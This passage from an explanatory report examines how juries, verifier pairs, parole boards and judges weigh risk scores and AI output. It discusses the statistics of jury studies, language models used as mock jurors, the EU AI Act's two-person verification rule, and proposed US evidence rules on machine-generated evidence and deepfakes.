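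Some jurors may also have thought that any risk was enough. Knighton, Murrie and colleagues (2014), in *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, surveyed 153 jurors after 14 Texas trials, all of which ended in commitment. Texas law requires that a man be "likely" to reoffend but doesn't define the word. In the survey, 54 per cent of jurors said that a man with a 1 per cent chance of reoffending was likely to do so. When the chance was 15 per cent, 82 per cent of jurors considered him likely to reoffend, and at 50 per cent all of them did.

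A juror who considers a 1 per cent risk enough to confine a man could believe every score and still vote to confine every man. This would explain why scores don't change verdicts, but not why jurors' estimates of the men's risk showed no link to the scores in the larger survey.

The thresholds themselves may be misleading. The questions always ran from the lowest percentage to the highest, which Knighton and colleagues acknowledge could have drawn people towards low answers. The jurors had also just voted to confine someone, and their answers differed according to his score on the Static-99:

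| Score jurors heard | Trials | Jurors | Share who called a 1% chance "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate-low | 4 | 43 | 74% |
| Moderate-high | 7 | 75 | 52% |
| High | 3 | 35 | 31% |

Knighton and colleagues see this as a sign of motivated reasoning. Jurors who wanted to confine a man with a low score may have lowered their threshold until he exceeded it.

Real jurors say they value risk instruments. *Jurors' Views on the Value and Objectivity of Mental Health Experts Testifying* (Boccaccini, Murrie and Turner, 2014) reports a survey of 161 jurors from 14 trials. Most thought that experts who used risk instruments could predict more accurately than experts who didn't. *Jurors report that risk measure scores matter in sexually violent predator trials* (Turner, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 462 jurors from 40 trials. They said that scores influenced them,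 but less than a man's history of sexual offending, his failure to change and his lack of remorse.

These surveys probably overlap, because the 26 trials and 299 jurors in one and the 14 trials and 161 jurors in another add up to the 40 trials and 460 jurors in the third. We therefore shouldn't treat Turner and colleagues' results as independent confirmation of the other two.

Self-reports can show what jurors remember, what they believe about risk instruments and which reasons they are willing to give, but they are much weaker evidence about what caused a vote. A high score might lead a juror to see a man's blank expression as a lack of remorse, and she might then sincerely report that his lack of remorse persuaded her. Turner and colleagues found that jurors who said the scores had influenced them were especially likely to rate the man as high risk. The scores may have persuaded these jurors,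 or the jurors may have cited them because they supported an existing opinion.

An opposing expert might make jurors more cautious. Jurors in both of Boccaccini's surveys were more sceptical about predictions of reoffending when the defence had called an expert too. But only seven of the 26 trials in the larger survey had a defence expert. Defence lawyers may struggle to find experts willing to testify for the most dangerous men, so jurors in those seven trials may have given lower risk ratings because the men were less dangerous.

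### Why 480 jurors can count as 112

Jurors who have heard the same trial and argued about it together tend to give similar answers. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between juries rather than between members of the same jury. It is zero if members of a jury are no more alike than strangers, and one if they always agree. The design effect shows how much information the similarity costs:

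design effect = 1 + (jurors per jury − 1) × intraclass correlation

If, for example, the correlation between jurors on the same twelve-person jury is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3, or 4.3. A study of 480 jurors in 40 juries then has about as much information as one of 480 ÷ 4.3, or 112, independent people. The correlation should be close to zero if mock jurors watch the same film and vote privately before they talk. If every jury is unanimous, the correlation for verdicts is one, and the 480 jurors count as 40 independent people.

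Suppose half of these juries hear a risk score and half hear a clinician, and about half the jurors in each condition vote for commitment. If the jurors were independent, the margin of error on the difference between conditions would be about 9 percentage points either way. With a design effect of 4.3, it is about 19 points. The researchers could find no difference and still be unable to rule out a 15-point effect, which would matter a great deal to the men concerned. A claim of no effect therefore needs a margin of error that accounts for the grouping of jurors into juries, or an equivalence test like the ones Xie used on the Japanese sentencing data.

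Ignoring the grouping also produces false positives. In the same example, treating all 480 jurors as independent would give a significant result about a third of the time when there was no real difference, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

Knighton and colleagues tested their finding about thresholds as if the 153 jurors were independent, although they came from only 14 trials, and got a p-value of 0.004. They say that 14 trials were too few for a multilevel model, the usual way to allow for jurors who served together. Dividing the test statistic by the design effect gives a rough correction. With a correlation of 0.3 between jurors in the same trial, the p-value would rise to about 0.42, and a correlation of just 0.07 would push it above 0.05. The pattern in the table may be real, but it could easily come from a few unusual juries.

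The larger Texas survey has a similar limit, because it included only 26 men with scores, however many jurors filled in the questionnaire. A correlation between the men's scores and each jury's average rating would have to be about 0.39 or more to reach significance. The survey is good evidence that scores didn't dominate jurors' opinions, but it can't rule out a modest influence.

The South Carolina analysis did account for jurors having served together. Its design also helped, because the project interviewed only about three jurors per trial. If the correlation between jurors from the same trial were 0.3, those 214 jurors would provide as much information as about 127 independent people, which is more than the 480 jurors in the example would provide. Researchers studying juries should generally spend their money on more juries rather than on more jurors from each.

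### Students, summaries and low stakes

Using students as mock jurors, which critics often complain about, is less of a problem when researchers are comparing two kinds of evidence. If students are more lenient than other people by the same amount whether they hear a score or a clinician, the difference between the two conditions is unaffected. The comparison is distorted only if students differ from other people more in their response to one kind of evidence than to the other.

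Bornstein's 1999 review found few differences between students and other mock jurors, or between written and filmed trials. But *Reality check* (McCabe, Krauss and Lieberman, 2010) found differences in a simulated commitment hearing, the kind of case where juries hear risk scores. It compared 138 students with a more representative group of 240 mock jurors. The representative group was more punitive and more persuaded by clinical testimony, and the students scored higher on need for cognition. Student experiments may therefore underestimate how much real jurors prefer clinical testimony, although Krauss and Lee found the preference among undergraduates too.

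Even a uniform difference in leniency can matter once jurors deliberate. Under majority rule, a ten-point rise in each juror's chance of voting for commitment affects juries most in close cases. Among harsher jurors, an increase from 0.70 to 0.80 raises a twelve-person jury's chance of voting for commitment by only about seven points, because most juries would have done so anyway. Researchers who test lenient students could therefore measure the effect on individuals correctly but overestimate the effect on verdicts.

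Written summaries probably exaggerate a score's influence, since a number is easier to notice on a single page than in a long trial. They may also understate a clinician's influence. Both distortions would make scores seem more influential in experiments than they are in court, which is consistent with the gap between Scurich and Krauss's results and the Texas survey.

The effect of real consequences is harder to judge. A juror may demand more proof before sending someone to prison, but may also fear releasing a man who will attack a child. Comparing verdicts in real and simulated trials won't settle this, because the cases differ too. Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019) came closer in *Communicating violence risk during testimony* by asking 155 people who had served on criminal juries about a hypothetical defendant. These former jurors, whose decisions still had no consequences, tended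 to follow the expert's opinion of his risk, so jury experience doesn't seem to make people immune to expert predictions.

Short discussions could bias results in either direction. A juror who half remembers a program's error rate might need an hour to find it in her notes and explain it, but a longer discussion also gives the majority more time to wear her down. The Delaware experiment can't show which way the bias runs, because the researchers didn't control how long juries deliberated.

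### Language models as jurors

Using language models, the programs behind chatbots, as mock jurors would avoid the need to recruit 480 people for forty juries. Most tests of this idea have asked models to act as individual jurors, without deliberation.

Harrington and Stillwell gave about 1,200 people one of four wordings of a co-defendant's confession. The participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely it made them to find the defendant guilty. Each model then received the same material with a participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and had to give a rating as that person:

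| Model | Average error | Average overestimate (+) or underestimate (−) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Harrington and Stillwell compare these errors with 2.03, the average distance between a person's rating and the human average. Their description suggests that they measured the models' errors against individual people's ratings. If so, this standard is harsh, because two people chosen at random usually differ from each other by more than either differs from the average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, two people would typically differ by about 2.9 points. GPT-4.1 would then have predicted people's ratings slightly better than another participant's rating would, and only Claude would have done clearly worse.

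Low error doesn't make GPT-4.1 a good substitute, because a model could achieve it by always answering near the human average. Such a model would be useless for finding out whether one wording is more damaging than another. Some models also did worse when they simulated people who were poorer, less educated or from ethnic minorities. Harrington and Stillwell report better accuracy after training an open-source model on the human answers, though they describe these results as preliminary.

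Nicholas Schweitzer and Jessica Salerno tested commercial "AI mock jurors" on two cases in 2025. According to a jury consultant writing for the law firm Holland & Hart, they found that the predictions differed widely from human decisions and from one another, and that even the same product gave inconsistent answers.

Francesco Pompedda and colleagues got results that look more promising, but they tested language models instead of people. According to University of Reading's *AI shows promise in evaluating complex forensic evidence* (2025), they repeated Garrett and colleagues' 2020 firearm experiment and gave some of the models extra forensic knowledge. The models became less inclined to find guilt when cross-examination exposed weaknesses in the evidence, and those with extra knowledge were more cautious. Unlike the human participants, the models never convicted when the evidence was inconclusive.

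In Rogers and Vanderplas's experiment, 7 per cent of people convicted after an inconclusive bullet comparison. A model that never made this mistake might be a good adviser but would be a poor simulated juror, because a lawyer or researcher relying on it would miss an error that a better instruction might prevent. Teaching a model more forensic science would make it even less like a typical juror.

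Models may also agree with one another too much to be useful for studying deliberation. Yongjie Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge a sexual assault case. *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* compares the models with 752 university students from an earlier study. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models varied less than people and needed more evidence to convict, though they shared some human biases. If 30 per cent of people would convict in a case, a jury of twelve would begin unanimous for acquittal only about 1 per cent of the time, whereas twelve copies of a model that nearly always acquits would usually begin unanimous and have no disagreement to discuss.

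The chatbots in the North Carolina mock trial disagreed at first. UNC School of Law reports that ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was torn, and that ChatGPT changed its position after discussion. But they deliberated over only one case, and no human jury heard it for comparison. The law professor Eisha Jain pointed out that real jurors draw on their own lives, for example by remembering how they made decisions at 15. In Lynch and Laguna's study, Black jurors' experiences of the police gave the others information they lacked. A model can invent such experiences, but counting them would not show how often real jurors have them to share.

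To stand in for human juries, groups of models would have to reproduce how often juries begin with each split of votes, how often each split leads to conviction, and which mistakes spread during discussion, as well as the overall conviction rate in the same trial. The Delaware recordings could provide a human benchmark for DNA evidence, but a new trial would be safer because the published results may be in a model's training data.

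## What juries suggest about having groups check AI output in legal decisions

Courts and agencies that worry about AI often ask a person to review its output, and sometimes ask several. The argument for using several is that if one reviewer accepts whatever the program reports, the others may still notice a mistake, provided they each check for themselves.

Jury research gives reasons to doubt that groups are a reliable check on AI output in legal decisions. People who look at the same output and file may not be checking it independently, and a group may not act on a mistake that one member notices.

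### When a second reviewer catches more

Suppose a reviewer accepts half of a program's wrong outputs. If a second reviewer is equally fallible and checks independently, both will accept 25 per cent of the wrong outputs (0.5 × 0.5). If the second reviewer always makes the same mistakes as the first, both will accept 50 per cent, so the second review catches no errors that the first missed.

Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Let *m* be the chance that each reviewer misses an error, and *r* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then:

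chance that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.5 and a correlation of 0.4, both miss 35 per cent of errors.

Reviewers who work separately still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. Suppose 40 per cent of a program's errors leave no visible sign, and each reviewer misses one in six of the rest. Each reviewer then misses half of all the errors. Two reviewers working separately would both miss about 42 per cent, and even twelve would all miss about 40 per cent.

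The simple calculation also assumes that people check as carefully when they know a colleague will check too. If knowing this made each reviewer miss 71 per cent of errors instead of 50, two independent reviewers would together miss about half, the same as one careful reviewer.

The rule for combining opinions matters as well. Suppose three reviewers each independently catch half the errors, and the group rejects an output only if a majority objects. The group also catches half. If each reviewer catches only 30 per cent, the group catches about 22 per cent. If any one reviewer can block an output, the group catches 88 per cent in the first case and 66 per cent in the second, but it also blocks more correct outputs. If each reviewer wrongly rejects one correct output in ten, the group would block 27 per cent of correct outputs.

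In the COMPAS experiment, people working alone followed 53 per cent of the program's wrong predictions, and groups that talked until they agreed followed 68 per cent. Suppose two people had instead judged each case separately, and a court acted on a prediction only if both accepted it. If each behaved as people did alone, the pair would have accepted at most 53 per cent of the wrong predictions, and 28 per cent if their mistakes were independent. But they would also have rejected at least 37 per cent of the correct predictions, and 60 per cent if their mistakes were independent. Separate checks with a veto therefore make most sense when acting on a wrong output does much more harm than ignoring a correct one, as when the police are about to arrest someone.

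### Two people to confirm a match

The European Union's AI Act has a rule of this kind for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

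The rule, in Article 14(5), doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers systems the Act lists by use, including remote biometric identification.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Someone can lose their liberty over a false match in these areas, so the rule may be missing where people need it most.

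The word "separately" suggests that the lawmakers wanted two checks rather than a discussion. But the article doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer, or whether either may see the program's similarity score. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. An officer could therefore run a search, confirm the result and ask a colleague to confirm it too.

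Even two conscientious verifiers who don't know each other might make the same mistake. A search program picks the most similar face from what may be millions, so when it is wrong it will often have found a lookalike, and neither verifier could easily tell that the face belonged to someone else. The verifiers might do better if they saw the candidate among several other lookalikes, without knowing which one the program had chosen, and recorded their answers before talking. The article allows this procedure but does not require it.

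Article 14 also requires that reviewers of high-risk systems be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Awareness alone may not help much, given how little the Loomis-style warnings changed people's decisions.

### Boards and panels

Parole boards and panels of judges also make decisions in groups, but their work differs from a jury's in ways that could help or hurt. This table describes the usual arrangements, though practice varies between places:

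| | Jury | Two verifiers under Article 14(5) | Parole board | Panel of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | None needed | Training in the task | Experience of prisoners and release | Training in law |
| Cases | One | Many | Many | Many |
| Who argues against the output | Opposing lawyer, sometimes an expert | Nobody | Often only the prisoner | Opposing lawyer |
| Decision rule | Unanimity in most criminal trials | Both must confirm | Majority | Majority |

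Experts in law or parole are not necessarily experts in software. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, cites experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring and neglected base rates, much like lay people. It also describes a bail experiment in which a rule with only two factors best predicted the decisions of about three quarters of the participants, although judges claim to weigh many more. If all three members of a panel rely on the same two facts, their agreement adds little to the judgment of any one of them.

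Someone who sees hundreds of a program's outputs could learn where it fails, but parole boards get one-sided feedback. They may find out that a prisoner they released has committed another crime, but they can't find out whether a prisoner they kept in would have reoffended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss this as the selective label problem, which also makes it hard for researchers to compare programs with judges. A board that wrongly refuses parole because of a high score never sees its mistake, and may come to trust high scores more than it should.

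Feedback matters even more when nobody can inspect the program. Most risk tools in use are simple points systems or close to it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one use of advanced machine learning in this field. The Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. A board member could not work through a random forest by hand, as they could with a points table.

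Opponents help because they have a reason to look for mistakes, but many legal decisions are made without an active opponent. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond to only 6 per cent of the debt collection cases filed in the Los Angeles Superior Court. When the defendant doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking whether the file meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that 4 per cent of the cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

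The audit shows one way to organise a group check. Law students reviewed each case independently for about 14 minutes, and the researchers took the majority answer of three reviewers on each requirement. The first two reviewers agreed 88 to 97 per cent of the time on the five requirements that at least one case failed. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most cases met most requirements. A court could use disagreements between reviewers to choose which files to examine more closely, which would take less time than having three people discuss every file.

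### Judges who overrule the program

Studies of real judges mostly don't support the assumption, behind the argument for group review, that a person reviewing alone will defer to a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, that judges often override them, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia found that the influence of the recommendations declined over time. If judges were gradually handing over their decisions, one would expect that influence to grow.

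The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, in which judges received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk tool, in some cases but not in others. When judges had the recommendations, they followed them 70 per cent of the time. But their error rates did not differ significantly between the two sets of cases, either for treating people who did not reoffend as dangerous or for treating people who did reoffend as safe.

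An agreement rate such as the 70 per cent figure can't show by itself how much the judges relied on the tool. The trial covered 1,891 cases. If half of them included a recommendation and about 30 per cent of defendants had the outcome in question, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. A large effect is therefore unlikely on that comparison, but a small one is still possible.

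More deference would not have helped in that trial. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations were wrong more often than judges deciding alone, and that the PSA recommended cash bail too readily. Judges elsewhere might have done better by deferring more. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than an algorithm when they overrode it, while others made worse ones. The worse judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address didn't predict misconduct particularly well. In Virginia, when judges departed from the recommendations, they tended to give Black people longer sentences.

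These results suggest that if the main problem is judges overriding a tool for bad reasons, a second reviewer should check the overrides as well as the outputs that judges accept. Checking only the overrides could make people defer more, because accepting the output would then be less work. This may have happened with RisCanvi in Catalonia.

These findings may not apply to juries or to other kinds of AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature exhaustively, and nearly all the good studies concern a few tools in American courts. The judges had other information about the defendants and long experience of predicting risk themselves. Jurors have no comparable experience of separating a DNA mixture, so they may be less confident in rejecting the software's results. The judges also mostly decided alone. Their behaviour weakens the claim that individuals always need protecting from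 a risk score, but it doesn't show what a panel would do.

### Making it easier to disagree

A group could appoint someone to argue against the AI. Chiang and colleagues followed their COMPAS experiment with *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), in which a large language model took this role. They compared four versions of the advocate, which challenged either the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion, and either replied to group members or did not.

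The researchers found evidence suggesting that the advocates that challenged the AI could help groups rely on it more appropriately, usually without adding much to the members' workload. People thought more highly of the advocates that could reply. It makes sense that the advocate's target mattered, because an advocate that always opposes the majority will defend the AI whenever the majority has rejected it.

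An advocate that objects every time can improve decisions only if the group can tell its good objections from its bad ones. Suppose its objections led groups to reject an extra 20 per cent of COMPAS's predictions, at the same rate whether the predictions were right or wrong. In 100 cases like those in the test pool, the groups would avoid about nine wrong answers and lose about eleven right ones. A language model can probably produce a plausible objection to almost anything, so members might also defer to the advocate instead of to the AI they are checking.

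Nobody seems to have tried a chatbot devil's advocate with a mock jury. It would suit a parole board or a pair of verifiers better, since jurors must decide on the evidence they heard in court, and the lawyers could not reply to new arguments a chatbot raised in the jury room. In a trial, the opposing lawyer already has the job of challenging the AI output, so a devil's advocate may be most useful where there is no opposing lawyer.

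Another way to encourage disagreement is to give reviewers evidence they can show one another. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that suggests whether a default judgment file meets each legal requirement and points to the quotations or tables that support its answer. On average, law students who used it were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster per requirement than those without it. The 66 students worked alone and had more time than court staff do, so the experiment doesn't show how a group under time pressure would perform.

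There is still good reason to expect citations to help groups. Jurors found it easy to correct one another about the half-brother's DNA because anyone could follow the explanation. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks the assistant has misread the date of a last payment can point to the line in the file. Worledge and colleagues note that explanations describing a model's supposed reasoning have increased over-reliance in earlier studies, whereas explanations that let people check the evidence can reduce it. Citations suit document review best, because face recognition and DNA programs don't work from lines of text that a reviewer could check.

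How carefully people check AI output may also depend on what they see their colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explored this with a computer simulation of 400 users who repeatedly face a task. Each user can answer alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it with extra effort. Users learn from experience how good the AI is, but those who don't check its answers come to rate it more highly than those who do.

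The simulation then makes users more inclined to accept answers unchecked when more of their neighbours did so in the previous round. Users checked 29 per cent of the time without this social pull and 0.2 per cent at its strongest setting. Letting users learn from each other's results, without the social pull, brought their opinions of the AI closer together but hardly changed how much they over-relied on it.

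Biswas also tested remedies in a setting with hard tasks and a poor AI, where users checked only 4 per cent of answers. Making checks easier raised this to 12 per cent, weakening social influence raised it to 17 per cent, and letting users see one another's checks raised it to 100 per cent.

Biswas used a model rather than observing people, and did not fit it to data. The central result follows largely from the assumption that seeing others accept an answer makes acceptance more attractive. The comparison between remedies is also uneven, because seeing others check had more than three times as much influence in the model as seeing others accept. When seeing others check had less influence, the recovery was only partial.

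The simulation is still useful for designing a test. An experimenter could ask pairs of verifiers to review face matches, showing one group only that a colleague had clicked "confirm", a second group which features the colleague had compared, and a third group nothing about the colleague's review. If Biswas is right, the first group should check the least. The simulation alone doesn't justify redesigning a two-person procedure, but hiding the first person's answer until the second has finished takes almost no effort.

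### What US evidence rules would leave to jurors

American judges already decide which expert evidence juries may hear. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to be based on sufficient data and reliable methods, properly applied. The rule doesn't clearly cover an AI result presented without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works.

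Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards to the output itself. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. Many commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether a party should always have to provide an expert. The committee's May 2026 revision refers to artificial intelligence instead. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the output would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

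The draft note to the rule tells judges to ask some of the questions that jurors seem to neglect: whether anyone has tested the system in conditions like those in the case, whether its training data represent the population involved, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the opponent can get access to it. If judges asked these questions well, juries would hear less evidence from bad programs, and it would matter less that jurors pay little attention to validation.

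Jurors would still have to decide how much weight to give a result the judge had admitted. A finding that a method is more likely than not reliable doesn't tell them how often it errs. The draft note also acknowledges that nobody can cross-examine a program. It suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. That instruction is true but probably too general to help much, because it doesn't give jurors an error rate either.

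Proposed Rule 901(c) concerns deepfakes, convincing fakes made with AI. Today a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that a recording is genuine. Under the draft, an opponent who claims that AI fabricated the recording would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Wang and colleagues found that people couldn't reliably recognise AI-made media. According to Legal Theory Blog, for the first step they would require only a specific reason to believe that AI had generated or materially altered the evidence.

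A recording that passed this test could still be fake, and the jury would have to decide whether it was. The draft note also addresses the opposite danger, that jurors will stop trusting any recording. It says judges can exclude general demonstrations of how easy fakery is and can stop lawyers from making baseless claims. But judges can't stop a juror from saying in the jury room that anyone could have made the video on a phone.

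Neither rule is in force or seems likely to be soon. In May the committee decided against asking for a new round of comments on Rule 707. It also concluded that a deepfake rule was not yet warranted, but kept the draft of Rule 901(c) ready in case that changed. It arranged to hear from technical experts on both rules in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at the meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project by early November.

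The committee's main reason for waiting on deepfakes is that courts have seen few of them. Only 15 of 931 judges who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey had handled a case in which a party challenged evidence as a deepfake. But that figure includes only challenged evidence, so it would leave out any deepfake that fooled everyone. At the Boston meeting, a policy adviser from OpenAI said she didn't think there would be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*, a Mexican news report.

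Even if both rules took effect, they would apply only in federal courts, and state courts hear most American criminal trials. Courts would also find it hard to learn from juries' mistakes, because Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) generally bars jurors from testifying about their deliberations when a party challenges the verdict. If a jury convicted because no juror felt able to question a program, an appeals court would probably never find out.
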